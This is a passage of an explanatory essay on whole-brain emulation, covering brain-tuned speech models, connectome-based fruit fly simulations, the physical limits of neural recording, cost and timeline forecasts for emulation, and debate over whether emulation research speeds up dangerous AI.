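The most direct way to find out what brain data adds is to train an existing AI model on it and see what changes. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), from Mariya Toneva's research group, does this with speech models, which handle the sounds of language better than its meaning. The researchers trained these models further to predict the brain responses of people listening to stories, as recorded by fMRI.

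The tuned models improved most on tasks that depend on meaning, and kept their ability on simpler tasks such as recognizing sounds. Training on brain data therefore helped with something other than predicting brain activity. The gain was modest, since the models started out weak at grasping meaning and the researchers still see room for improvement. A large language model already learns a great deal about meaning from text, so the same recordings might help it much less.

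Any result like this could have a duller explanation. Tuning gives the model more training on stories, which might help it even if the brain recordings were worthless. Random numbers did at least as well as EEG features in one of the tests by Li and colleagues, so the worry is not far-fetched. Two comparisons deal with it:

- Repeat the tuning with the recordings matched to the wrong parts of the story. The model hears just as many stories, and the recordings have the same statistics, but they no longer carry information about what the listener was hearing.
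- Replace the recordings with the internal activity of a larger AI model that processes the same stories. If this works as well or better, the brain is a useful teacher but an unnecessary one.

The contribution of the brain signal is then the difference between two scores:

gain from the brain = score with real recordings − score with mismatched recordings

One detail of the study suggests that the brain signal itself mattered. The recordings came from both the auditory cortex, which handles sound, and later language areas, which handle meaning. According to the researchers, tuning on the later areas alone would have made the models substantially worse at speech tasks. If the benefit came only from training on more stories, the choice of brain area should have made little difference. However, some areas also produce noisier recordings than others, which might explain part of the effect.

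Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, list this method among several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They hope that an AI system that represents the world more like people do will learn new concepts from few examples and cope better with situations unlike its training. It might also be more likely to do what its users mean when their instructions are ambiguous.

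They list this separately from embodied digital twins, their term for models trained on both brain activity and behavior and then placed in a virtual body. They count embodied digital twins, which are very close to the lo-fi proposal, as an attempt to simulate a mind. Tuning an AI model on brain data is much less ambitious. The result is still an AI model whose behavior is mostly learned from text or audio, and recordings from many people can improve it without making it resemble any of them.

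### Whether brain data is worth its cost

The strongest argument against relying on brain data is economic. Byrnes's 2021 point about YouTube addressed the first of two possibilities he considered. If ordinary neural networks can reach human-level AI once they are large enough, brain recordings might speed up training, but developers will use video instead because they have so much more of it. If neural networks are the wrong kind of algorithm, training them to predict brain activity as well would not fix that.

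The difference in quantity is enormous. Byrnes's 100,000 years of video comes to about 877 million hours. The Stanford project plans to collect 14,000:

877,000,000 / 14,000 ≈ 63,000

Brain recordings would matter as much as video only if an hour in Stanford's scanners taught a model as much as seven years of YouTube video. A supporter of brain recordings in the same discussion conceded that ordinary deep learning might be advancing too fast for the recordings to keep up, and it has advanced a great deal since.

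The argument is weaker against tuning than against training from scratch. Centaur's developers made Llama much better at predicting people's behavior by training it on 254 million tokens, far less text than the internet contains, and adding only 0.15% to its parameters. A few thousand hours of good brain recordings might similarly adjust a model that had already learned most of what it knew from text and video. Byrnes's second case also omits the possibility that recordings might help researchers find the right algorithm even if they were useless as training data.

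But Centaur shows equally well how much developers can do without a scanner, since its data came from published experimental results that were already publicly available. A company that wants its AI to be more humanlike can buy more human choices, ratings and conversations, and the experiments so far don't show that brain data would help more for the same money. The brain-tuning result shows that recordings can help a speech model with meaning, but not that they help more than using a larger language model as the teacher, which can supply unlimited examples with no scanner noise.

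The objection is also a forecast about commercial developers, who aren't the only possible customers for brain data. Mineault and colleagues, who wrote partly for people who fund AI safety research, favor methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable. A funder with those priorities might pay for data that no company would buy. Philanthropists are already paying for Stanford's brain data.

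Cheap behavioral data is still relevant to copying a particular person, though YouTube is not. An hour in a scanner should be compared with another hour of interviews, in which the interviewer can ask directly about the person's childhood, their regrets and what makes them angry. Any advantage of scanning would have to come from things the person can't or won't put into words. Researchers could test for such an advantage by interviewing one group of volunteers for ten hours each, and giving a second group five hours of interviews and five in a scanner. They would build a model of each volunteer and, a year later, compare its predictions with decisions the volunteer had made in the meantime.

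## Simulations built from wiring maps as a comparison

Supporters of the structural route would rather have a wiring map than more hours of scanning or interviews. They now have one for the fruit fly, and the simulations built from it are a useful benchmark for activity-trained models. Some of the researchers who built these simulations tested their predictions by switching neurons on and off in living flies.

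### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are about the simplest model of a spiking cell. The voltage *v* of each neuron drifts back toward its resting level, and input from other cells, *g*, pushes it up or down:

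d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*ᵣₑₛₜ)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

When a neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up if the firing neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage gets 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, a resting neuron would fire only if spikes arrived through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

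The value 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The connectome supplied the synapse counts, software predicted each neuron's transmitter, and the other constants came from earlier work on flies. Nobody trained the model on recordings of brain activity.

Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated or silenced neurons in the model, noted the effect on MN9, and compared the results with experiments on living flies.

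| Test | Cases | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types known to respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| The same types, known to trigger the proboscis when activated | 10 | 8 |
| Types known to be necessary for the response to sugar | 5 | 3 |
| New screen: types predicted to trigger the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| New screen: types predicted not to | 95 | 91 |
| Types predicted to be necessary for the response to water | 6 | 5 |
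| Types predicted not to be | 5 | 4 |

Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 cell types in the screen made flies extend the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have scored 87% on the screen, compared with the model's 95%. On the other predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

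Other results are more impressive. Ten of the 11 cell types that the model picked out in the screen triggered the proboscis, while a random pick would have succeeded about one time in eight. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. Although researchers had linked one group of taste neurons to an attraction to low salt, the model correctly predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar.

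Sourmpis and colleagues found that generic networks trained on recordings did poorly at predicting perturbations in mice. The fly model did well at a similar test without any training. But its predictions were mostly about whether a cell would fire at all, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its firing rates to be accurate. It also does badly with inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. Another error involved a cell type that probably signals with neuropeptides, which the model omits.

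For the same reason, the simulated fly brain is inactive without a stimulus. A real brain is always active, and this ongoing activity is much of what the zebrafish forecasters were trying to predict, so the fly model can't be tested on that task.

### Adding a guess about the task

The second model covers part of the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues started with the wiring of 64 cell types. They then added a guess that the circuit is supposed to detect motion (Janelia, *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*, 2024).

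The network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The team assumed that cells of one type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million unknowns. The team set the 734 numbers by backpropagation, training the network to detect motion in video clips, and used no recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points.

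They then compared the ten versions that detected motion best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Researchers had already established whether 32 cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the cells that respond to motion in a particular direction.

Training on the guessed task contributed little to the perfect score, since versions with the full wiring and random values for the unknown numbers also predicted light and dark preferences well. Predicting the response to direction was harder and required both the wiring and the training.

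Even with both, training did not always produce the same answer. One cell type responds to upward motion in real flies, but it preferred upward motion in only some of the 50 trained versions, and downward motion or neither in the others. The versions with the correct direction did best on the motion task, but their average error was less than half a percent lower than that of the versions with the direction reversed. Recording that cell type in a living fly would show which versions had the direction right, and would also determine the predictions for two other types that feed into it. This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recordings narrow the predictions considerably once the wiring is known.

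It is unclear how far this method can go beyond vision. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades and can state the task precisely, but nobody can specify a task that would make a network store memories of a particular childhood or have a particular temper. The model also doesn't describe an individual fly, because Lappalainen and colleagues combined wiring from separate reconstructions and repeated one pattern across the visual field.

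Some neuroscientists think people expect too much detail from these models. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford report that predictions from wiring don't always match their recordings from the fly's visual system. Cell types that shared some of their connections didn't always respond to the same things. Clandinin compares the simulations to a pointillist painting, which gives a fair picture from a distance even though its individual dots mean little.

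### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the share of correct predictions in the paper by Philip Shiu, who was on the Eon team. If the figure comes from that paper, it describes a brain model without a body and doesn't measure how the virtual fly behaves.

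Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and then software converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for a simulated body, whose movements change what the fly senses next.

| Part of the performance | Where it came from |
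|---|---|
| When to walk, turn, groom or eat | Shiu's brain model, through a few output neurons |
| How to move the legs | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, with little effect on behavior |
| How strongly each output neuron affects the body | Chosen by hand |
| Learning, hunger and other internal states | Largely missing |

In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to motor circuits in the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon did not simulate those circuits, which contain roughly 15,000 neurons, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The article argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can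 turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step.

The connectome probably affected the virtual fly's behavior, since shuffled wiring almost never carried a sugar signal to MN9 in Shiu's experiments. Eon could find out how much it mattered by shuffling the virtual fly's wiring and releasing a video of that too. But even a clear difference between the videos would show only that the wiring helps determine which of a handful of ready-made behaviors the fly performs.

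Andregg has replied to critics that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope objects that Shiu's original model would then already have been a partial upload, as would any model that includes some anatomy. Andregg acknowledges that the fly can't form long-term memories, because the model's connections are fixed. The model therefore falls short of the 2008 roadmap's standard for learning, as most activity-trained models do.

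*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence about the wiring behind it. The team connected the 302-neuron wiring of a worm to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. The team thinks a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, because all the learning took place in the converter.

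Lo-fi models are open to the same objection. Mitelut's proposed Turing test would compare an emulator's behavior with the animal's, and a lo-fi emulator also needs a trained network to turn brain activity into behavior. If that network is powerful enough, it can produce the right movements even when the simulated brain activity is inaccurate.

### Mapping dead brains and recording living ones

The fly results don't show which route is better for a mouse or a human. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that mapping and recording face fundamentally different obstacles as brains get larger. Technicians can image a preserved brain for as long as they like, with many microscopes at once. Recording has to capture every neuron at the same time in a living animal, without harming it. Boyden and Körding (2025) point out in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that nobody can divide a living brain into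 parts and scan them in parallel.

Both had helped to work out the physical limits twelve years earlier. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, asked what it would take to record all 75 million neurons of a mouse brain every millisecond. Even at one bit per reading, that is 75 billion bits a second. They identified several constraints:

- **Heat.** Equipment that gives off more than about 40 milliwatts would warm the brain by over 2°C. That leaves half a billionth of a watt per neuron.
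- **Space.** The team assumed that probes could displace at most 1% of the brain without damaging it. An electrode can pick up cells no more than about 130 micrometers away, and the team estimated that a mouse would need one for every 100 neurons, or 750,000.
- **Light.** Visible light scatters after 25 to 200 micrometers of brain tissue, and a mouse's brain is several millimeters deep.
- **Magnetic resonance.** In a tenth of a second, water molecules wander about 37 micrometers, farther than the typical spacing between neurons in mouse cortex, which blurs the image.

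They concluded that every existing method would have to improve by orders of magnitude. Recording has improved a lot since then, but not by that much. Zanichelli and colleagues measure progress by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of readings per second, which they cap at 200. On this measure, the recording of a million mouse neurons at two images a second scores 2 million. A whole mouse brain recorded at the capped rate would score 14 billion, or 7,000 times as much.

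Marblestone and colleagues describe their limits as first approximations and suggest ways around them. The most interesting is a molecular "ticker tape", in which each neuron would make a strand of DNA or RNA whose errors depend on how active the cell is. Researchers would read the strands after the animal's death and could take as long as necessary, which is the main advantage mapping has over recording. But the method probably couldn't time individual spikes precisely for more than a few seconds, and it would require genetically engineering the neurons.

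Mapping mammalian brains is also at an early stage. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers about 120,000 neurons, far fewer than the million that researchers have recorded at once. A map of the whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and one of a human brain at least 2,000 times as much. So the argument is about which route can go further before it reaches a physical limit, not which is ahead today. Shiu is also one of the 2025 report's five authors, so the report isn't a neutral assessment of the structural route.

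### Whether every neuron is necessary

A supporter of the lo-fi route can accept all these limits and reply that a good model doesn't need every neuron. Suppose researchers divided the mouse brain into parcels of 1,000 neurons and took 100 readings a second from each, at ten bits a reading:

75,000 parcels × 100 × 10 = 75 million bits a second

This is a thousandth of the rate for recording every neuron. It would still take 75,000 recording sites spread throughout the brain, which is an engineering problem but doesn't obviously conflict with physics.

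The reply succeeds if scale separation holds for parcels of this size, and nobody knows whether it does. Models trained on neural activity still have to infer the neurons that weren't recorded. Simulations built from wiring maps have to infer the activity itself, which relies on a comparably uncertain assumption that the shape and chemistry of a dead cell reveal how it behaved when alive.

Researchers could compare the two approaches in larval zebrafish, where they can record most of the brain and also map it. They would teach a fish something, record its brain for several hours, stimulate a sample of its neurons with light, and then preserve and map the brain. One team would get recordings of 5% of the neurons, a second would get the wiring map and recordings from other fish, and a third would get the map and the 5% recordings. All three would predict what the fish had learned and the withheld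 effects of the stimulation.

Repeating this with different amounts of data would be the most informative part. If the first team did almost as well with 5% of the neurons as with 80%, the limits on recording mammals would matter much less. If its accuracy dropped sharply while the second team's did not, the lo-fi route would look doubtful for any brain too large to record completely.

### Tests that already combine wiring and recordings

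Parts of such a comparison exist, and the results in worms are mixed. The perturbation experiments described earlier, published as *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, often contradicted predictions from anatomy. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes two later preprints in which the worm's wiring looks very unlike maps of its activity but can still help predict what neurons do. Both findings can be true, just as a road map can help forecast traffic even though it looks nothing like a map of traffic.

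Zebrafish will provide a cleaner test. Lueckmann and colleagues built their forecasting benchmark around a fish whose brain they also planned to map, which would be the first such pairing for a whole vertebrate brain. Adding the wiring would tell a model which other neurons connect to the one it is forecasting, and so might help it make use of their activity. The right comparison is between the real map and a shuffled one:

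gain from wiring = error with shuffled map − error with real map

A large gain would be strong evidence for combining the routes, but a small one would be harder to interpret, since calcium imaging at one frame a second might be too slow to show the effects of individual connections.

According to The Transmitter, Benjamin Cowley, now at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, built a model of the fly visual system before the full connectome existed. His team disabled selected neurons in male flies, recorded how their courtship changed, and trained a network on the results. When the connectome came out, it confirmed some of the model's predictions. So a model trained on data from living animals can correctly predict some anatomy, at least when the data include perturbations. Cowley warns that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match behavior or recordings.

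### Learning the link in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a plan that uses both kinds of data but collects most of the recordings from small animals. If *m* is everything a microscope can show about a neuron and its synapses, and *θ* is the set of numbers a simulation needs for them, the plan is to find a function *h* such that

*θ* = *h*(*m*)

In worms, flies and larval zebrafish, researchers can measure *m* and record neural activity. They would adjust *h* until simulations with the resulting *θ* reproduced the recordings and the effects of perturbation. They would then map a mammal's brain, apply *h* to each part of it, run the resulting simulation and check it against whatever partial recordings they had.

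Boyden and Körding want to start with *C. elegans*. They would stimulate a worm's neurons one at a time, image the responses throughout its nervous system, and map the same animal with expansion microscopy. This technique swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses and labeled proteins, including many that electron microscopes miss. To test the model, they might delete an ion channel in the simulation and use gene editing to delete it in a living worm.

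Larger brains have too many pairs of neurons to test them all, but a wiring map can help researchers choose which to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a way to do this in flies. An effectome is a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. With enough data, the method estimates these influences accurately even if unrecorded neurons affect the recorded ones, which was the problem in the two-neuron example. The analysis also suggests that fly brain activity divides into small, largely independent circuits. If experiments confirm this, researchers could study the circuits separately.

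The plan's main weakness is the step from small animals to large ones. A function learned from flies and fish would face a severe distribution shift in a human brain, which has different cell types and far larger neurons. Currier and Clandinin's results suggest that connections alone are a poor guide to function even within one fly, so *m* would have to include a lot of chemistry. It would also need electrical synapses, which current fly connectomes lack. Because a map captures a single moment, *h* would have to supply the brain's learning rules as well as its present activity. Before attempting a human brain, researchers could check some of this on the few pieces of mouse cortex for which they have both wiring and recordings.

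In this plan, *h* would probably still be a neural network trained on recorded activity, but the recordings would come from many animals, and the information about the individual would come from a preserved brain. Someone who wanted to be copied would therefore not have to spend years wearing electrodes. But without any recordings from that person's lifetime, it would be hard to check whether the copy's brain worked like the original's.

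## Estimates of when each route would reach a human emulation

Working groups at Foresight's Berkeley workshop in May 2024 estimated how much each route would cost and how long it would take. They produced the figures in two days, and Rao describes the results as ballpark estimates for comparison, which not all of the roughly 60 participants agreed on. The table converts the time estimates from years to dates, first for a project that started in May 2024 and then for one that starts in January 2027.

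| Project | Cost | Time | Begun May 2024 | Begun January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo-fi mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years | 2028 | 2031 |
| Lo-fi macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years | 2029–2030 | 2032–2033 |
| Lo-fi human | $1–2 billion | 7 years | 2031 | 2034 |
| Hi-fi human | $2–4 billion | About 10 years of research and 5 to build the first | 2034 or 2039 | 2037 or 2042 |

The hi-fi row has two dates because it is unclear whether the five years of building come after the ten years of research or overlap with them. A shorter list in the same document gives ten years in total.

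All these dates depend on funding. Participants thought enough money would let teams develop several technologies at once and finish sooner. They also expected better microscopes and AI tools to shorten the schedules considerably, but could not say whether costs would rise or fall.

### The mouse due in 2028

More than 30 of the 48 months estimated for a mouse emulation have passed, and there is no public sign that anyone has funded a $20 million project to build one. Netholabs comes closest, but it now expects AI and robots to come first.

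A group at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop had already outlined a plan for a lo-fi mouse emulation costing about $10 million. A team would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life, train a network to control a virtual copy of the animal, and then map the real brain's wiring to check that the network and the brain were equivalent. As a final test, the team would give the mouse new tasks at age two and see whether the model reacted the same way. Participants ranked the proposal sixth of eight in a vote. A team that started with a newborn mouse in January 2027 would still be recording it at the end of 2028.

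The scientific results are also far from emulating a whole mouse. The best models cover only the visual cortex of an animal watching a screen, and nobody has run one in a closed loop with a body. Emulating a whole mouse by May 2028 is therefore very unlikely, though a model that moves like a mouse in one familiar enclosure might be feasible.

The workshop's lo-fi group made a more modest prediction that has held up better. It expected a proof of principle in a non-mammal within two to four years, for $2.5 million to $10 million. The 2025 zebrafish model that produces both brain activity and swimming is much of the way to that proof, although its movements don't yet change its visual input.

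### Two schedules for two products

Participants expected different things from the two routes, so the table's estimates that the lo-fi route would reach a human at least three years sooner and for about half the price do not compare equivalent results. Participants listed the main benefit of hi-fi emulation as an emulated human accurate enough to share human values. For lo-fi emulation, they listed "human-like" AI that developers could easily modify and run with existing methods, and they described the work as modeling behavior and brain activity, with safe behavior as the central goal. They also suggested using lo-fi models to correct a hi-fi emulation, which would make little sense if the two were the same product.

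The lo-fi group's summary is the best evidence that the two routes' estimates differ mostly because their targets differ. It allows up to 20 years from 2024 for "comprehensive human modeling", and 2044 is later than either date for the hi-fi route. That is nearly triple the time lo-fi supporters estimated for a less complete model of a person.

The table puts the human model only three years after the mouse model, although a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Three years would be far too short if the team had to record the same share of individual neurons in both species. It is more reasonable if the human model would learn mostly from behavior and coarse recordings, but it would then be a different kind of model from the mouse model.

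Even the modest version of the 2031 date is doubtful, because Stanford's Digital Brain Project, a current study of people, expects to collect data until late 2031.

### Forecasts from outside the lo-fi program

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented a faster structural plan at the 2023 workshop. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 forum dialogue, he discussed it with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher. They estimated that the whole project would take 15 years and cost roughly $500 billion.

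Much of the cost depends on how much a scan has to show. Dalrymple thinks it must measure the density of many different proteins in each neuron's membrane, because these proteins control how the cell responds to its inputs. Expansion microscopy could label them. It would swell the brain to about 1.9 cubic meters, and one light-sheet microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic meters a second:

1.9 / 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of imaging

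The project would need around 600,000 microscopes to finish in ten years (about 3 × 10⁸ seconds). At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion.

Scanning with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, is much faster. Dalrymple estimated that if further research made it another ten times faster, 300 beamlines at $10 million each could scan the brain in ten years for $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few protein labels, so this works only if the shape of a neuron reveals its proteins. Dalrymple thought there was about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle. The workshop's estimate of $2–4 billion for a hi-fi human emulation is close to the X-ray price, which suggests that the workshop also assumed the easier case.

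An upload made this way might still fall short of the 2008 roadmap's standard. According to the dialogue, Dalrymple had said that the software might not reproduce how synapses change, so the upload might resemble Patient H.M., who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay, Schons sets a higher standard for emulation and expects a later date. He requires a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He expects such a model of a fruit fly or larval fish within three to eight years, for perhaps $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could easily cost ten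 times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

Even this later date is for a first human emulation that is generic, not a copy of a particular person, because Schons expects modelers to combine data from many brains. He calls transferring a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder".

Estimates for mapping can change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain could take 17 years and that correcting the software's errors by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Three years later, Schons estimated that a map could be made in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better tissue expansion, colored labels for individual neurons, and software that cuts the manual work by a factor of about 80.

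Recording has had no comparable breakthrough. Schons expects single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain infeasible during the period when he expects software to take over most of the error correction. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, says that structural imaging has made extraordinary advances while detailed recording from living brains remains difficult. If the workshop repeated its exercise today, it would have good reason to shorten the hi-fi schedule but much less reason to shorten the lo-fi one.

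Neuroscientists with no stake in these projects are far less optimistic. In a 2025 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median respondent put the probability that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to create an emulation at about 40%.

| Forecast | What it is a forecast of | Human date |
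|---|---|---|
| Workshop table, lo-fi | Human-like AI trained on brain activity and behavior | 2031 |
| Workshop's lo-fi group | "Comprehensive human modeling" | Up to 2044 |
| Workshop table, hi-fi | A running model built from a human connectome | 2034 or 2039 |
| Dalrymple | An upload, possibly unable to form new memories | Before 2040, with unlimited funding |
| Schons | A generic human brain that learns, in a virtual body | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
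| Surveyed neuroscientists | Whole brain emulation | About 2125 |

Differences in definition explain only part of this range. People who attend emulation workshops tend to think emulation is feasible, while most neuroscientists have never planned such a project. Neither group has a record of successful forecasts. Emulations of small animals will provide an early test of these estimates. Schons expects a good fly or fish emulation by 2034 at the latest, but the median neuroscientist doesn't expect even a worm emulation until 2045.

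### Dates for each use

Models that can stand in for laboratory experiments may arrive earlier than the workshop's dates. Models already exist that predict how the brains of mice and people respond to pictures and films, and by 2031 researchers could well have versions that cover more of the brain and more kinds of experiment. Predicting the effects of drugs or stimulation will probably take longer, because few current datasets include them.

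A humanlike digital worker by 2031 is also plausible, but probably not because of brain recordings. Ordinary AI models already finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher who supports lo-fi emulation, argued at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop that an emulation can compete only if its total cost, including scanning and running it, is no higher than the cost of AI that can do the same work. A human model that costs $1–2 billion to develop would have to offer something that such AI lacks.

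Almost nothing supports 2031 as a date for a copy of a particular person. If a volunteer started wearing a recorder in January 2027, a model finished in 2031 could learn from at most about four years of that person's life. No existing device could record those years in enough detail, and the model would lack earlier memories unless the person recalled them during the recording. Schons's forecast leaves out personal memories, so his estimate of the late 2040s is closer to an earliest date for such a copy than a best guess.

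### Whether brain-like AI would come first

Many people at the workshops hoped that emulations would arrive before other forms of advanced AI and help make them safe. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who objected to the 2021 recipe, doubts that this order is possible. He argues that a structural emulation won't work until researchers understand the brain's algorithms, and that developers could use the same understanding to build AI that learns like a brain but isn't a copy of any person. They could give it ten times as many cortical neurons as a human has, or replace human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. If the research were public, he would expect at most a couple of years between the first upload and this kind of AI.

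He argues that the understanding is needed because behavior is hard to build up from parts. During breastfeeding, for example, neurons that release the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes. Researchers spent decades finding a model of the individual cells that reproduced the bursts, even though they knew exactly what pattern they wanted. Someone assembling a whole brain often wouldn't know what pattern to look for, and so couldn't tell whether a missing detail mattered.

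Lo-fi supporters reply that they can skip this work, and the example partly supports them. A network could learn to produce a burst every few minutes from recordings of a nursing mother, without any account of how the cells work. This lets supporters answer Byrnes's point about understanding, but they still face the problem of situations that the recordings don't include. Some also concede that neuroscience would help design the network, even if it isn't strictly necessary.

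The lo-fi route would not necessarily produce a safe emulation before brain-like AI, because a lo-fi model is already a kind of brain-like AI. It is an ordinary neural network that developers can copy, enlarge and retrain. The workshop counted this as a benefit, but Byrnes worries about the same possibility with the structural route. He would prefer an emulation that nobody could understand or improve, since people could run it but not turn it into something else.

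### Whether emulation research makes AI more dangerous

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction argue that emulation research is harmful by default. They expect a project to produce many partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes over days or a patch of simulated cortex that can learn, before it produces a complete one. AI developers could enlarge these parts and train them for their own purposes. Only a complete emulation would have a human's values, so the project would create danger early but bring no benefit until the end. On this view, a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem leaves the world worse off.

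The argument applies especially to the lo-fi route, which uses machine learning to fill in whatever the recordings miss. Training a model to be more capable is easier than training it to be more human, so each gap that developers fill by rewarding good performance could make the model more useful but less like a person.

Investors are willing to fund such research. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses far less power than language models. The company reportedly raised 25 times the workshop's minimum cost for a lo-fi mouse emulation. Participants in Foresight's 2023 workshop discussed the same danger, and earlier debates about it had not reached a consensus.

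One reply from defenders of emulation research is that AI companies are advancing so fast without brain data that partial emulations would add very little. This is convincing for today's brain models, because language models can outperform them at any work task. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes that emulations will help control AI. A complete emulation could give its makers an advantage only if it had some ability that AI lacked, and the project would probably have put that ability into a computer before completing the emulation.

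The reply would also be weaker if governments restricted AI research. Emulation laboratories might then be among the few places still producing new learning algorithms. Supporters say society should fund emulation in precisely that case, because the work would have time to finish.

A second defense separates wiring maps from other emulation research. Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at complete human emulations would probably do harm, but he is enthusiastic about mapping whole brains. Laboratories have already studied small pieces of cortex intensively, so he thinks a complete map would teach AI developers little more about how cortex learns. A map also shows the brain at only one moment, so it doesn't show learning as it happens. This defense doesn't cover a lo-fi project that tries to copy the brain's learning rule, because the recordings such a project needs would also be the most useful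 to AI developers.

Others suggest emulating small animals first, since a simulated mouse is unlikely to become dangerous by itself. Critics answer that someone could take the simulated mouse's cortex, make it a thousand times larger and train it on other tasks. Nobody knows whether that would work, and existing models of mouse cortex can't be used to test it, because they predict recorded neural activity but don't learn as a cortex does.

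### Whether a seven-year project could still arrive first

Foresight's 2023 workshop made its strategy conditional on advanced AI not arriving very soon, but forecasts of its arrival have since moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for when a leading AI company would rather keep its AI than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's second-quarter update again shortened its timelines slightly.

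The group made a much stronger forecast in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026). Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A lo-fi human project that started in January 2027 and met the workshop's schedule would finish seven years later, in January 2034. It would arrive first only if the AI forecast were wrong by about six years, or if governments or companies slowed AI down by about that much. AI forecasts have been wrong before, and an error of six years is possible. But the project would also have to raise more than $1 billion immediately and keep to a schedule that the mouse work is already behind.

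The AI could arrive first and then speed up the emulation. That would help people who want to preserve someone, but the emulation would come too late to make that AI safe. Participants in the 2023 dialogue thought AI could take over image processing first, then modeling brain activity from wiring maps, then designing microscopes, and finally running the factories that make them. Schons doubts that speeding up some steps will make the whole project much faster, because it has dozens of interdependent stages, many of which involve handling living or preserved tissue.

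The lo-fi route has fewer such stages, and AI has already sped up the modeling, as it did for the zebrafish forecasts. Thiergart suspected in 2023 that networks the size of GPT-4 or its successor would be large enough to imitate brain activity, but that good recordings would be scarce. AI might design better recorders, but a year of one person's life still takes a year to record. A project can get the same number of hours by recording 12 people for a month each, which may be enough for a generic model but not for a copy of any of them.

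## Whether a trained model would have human motivations

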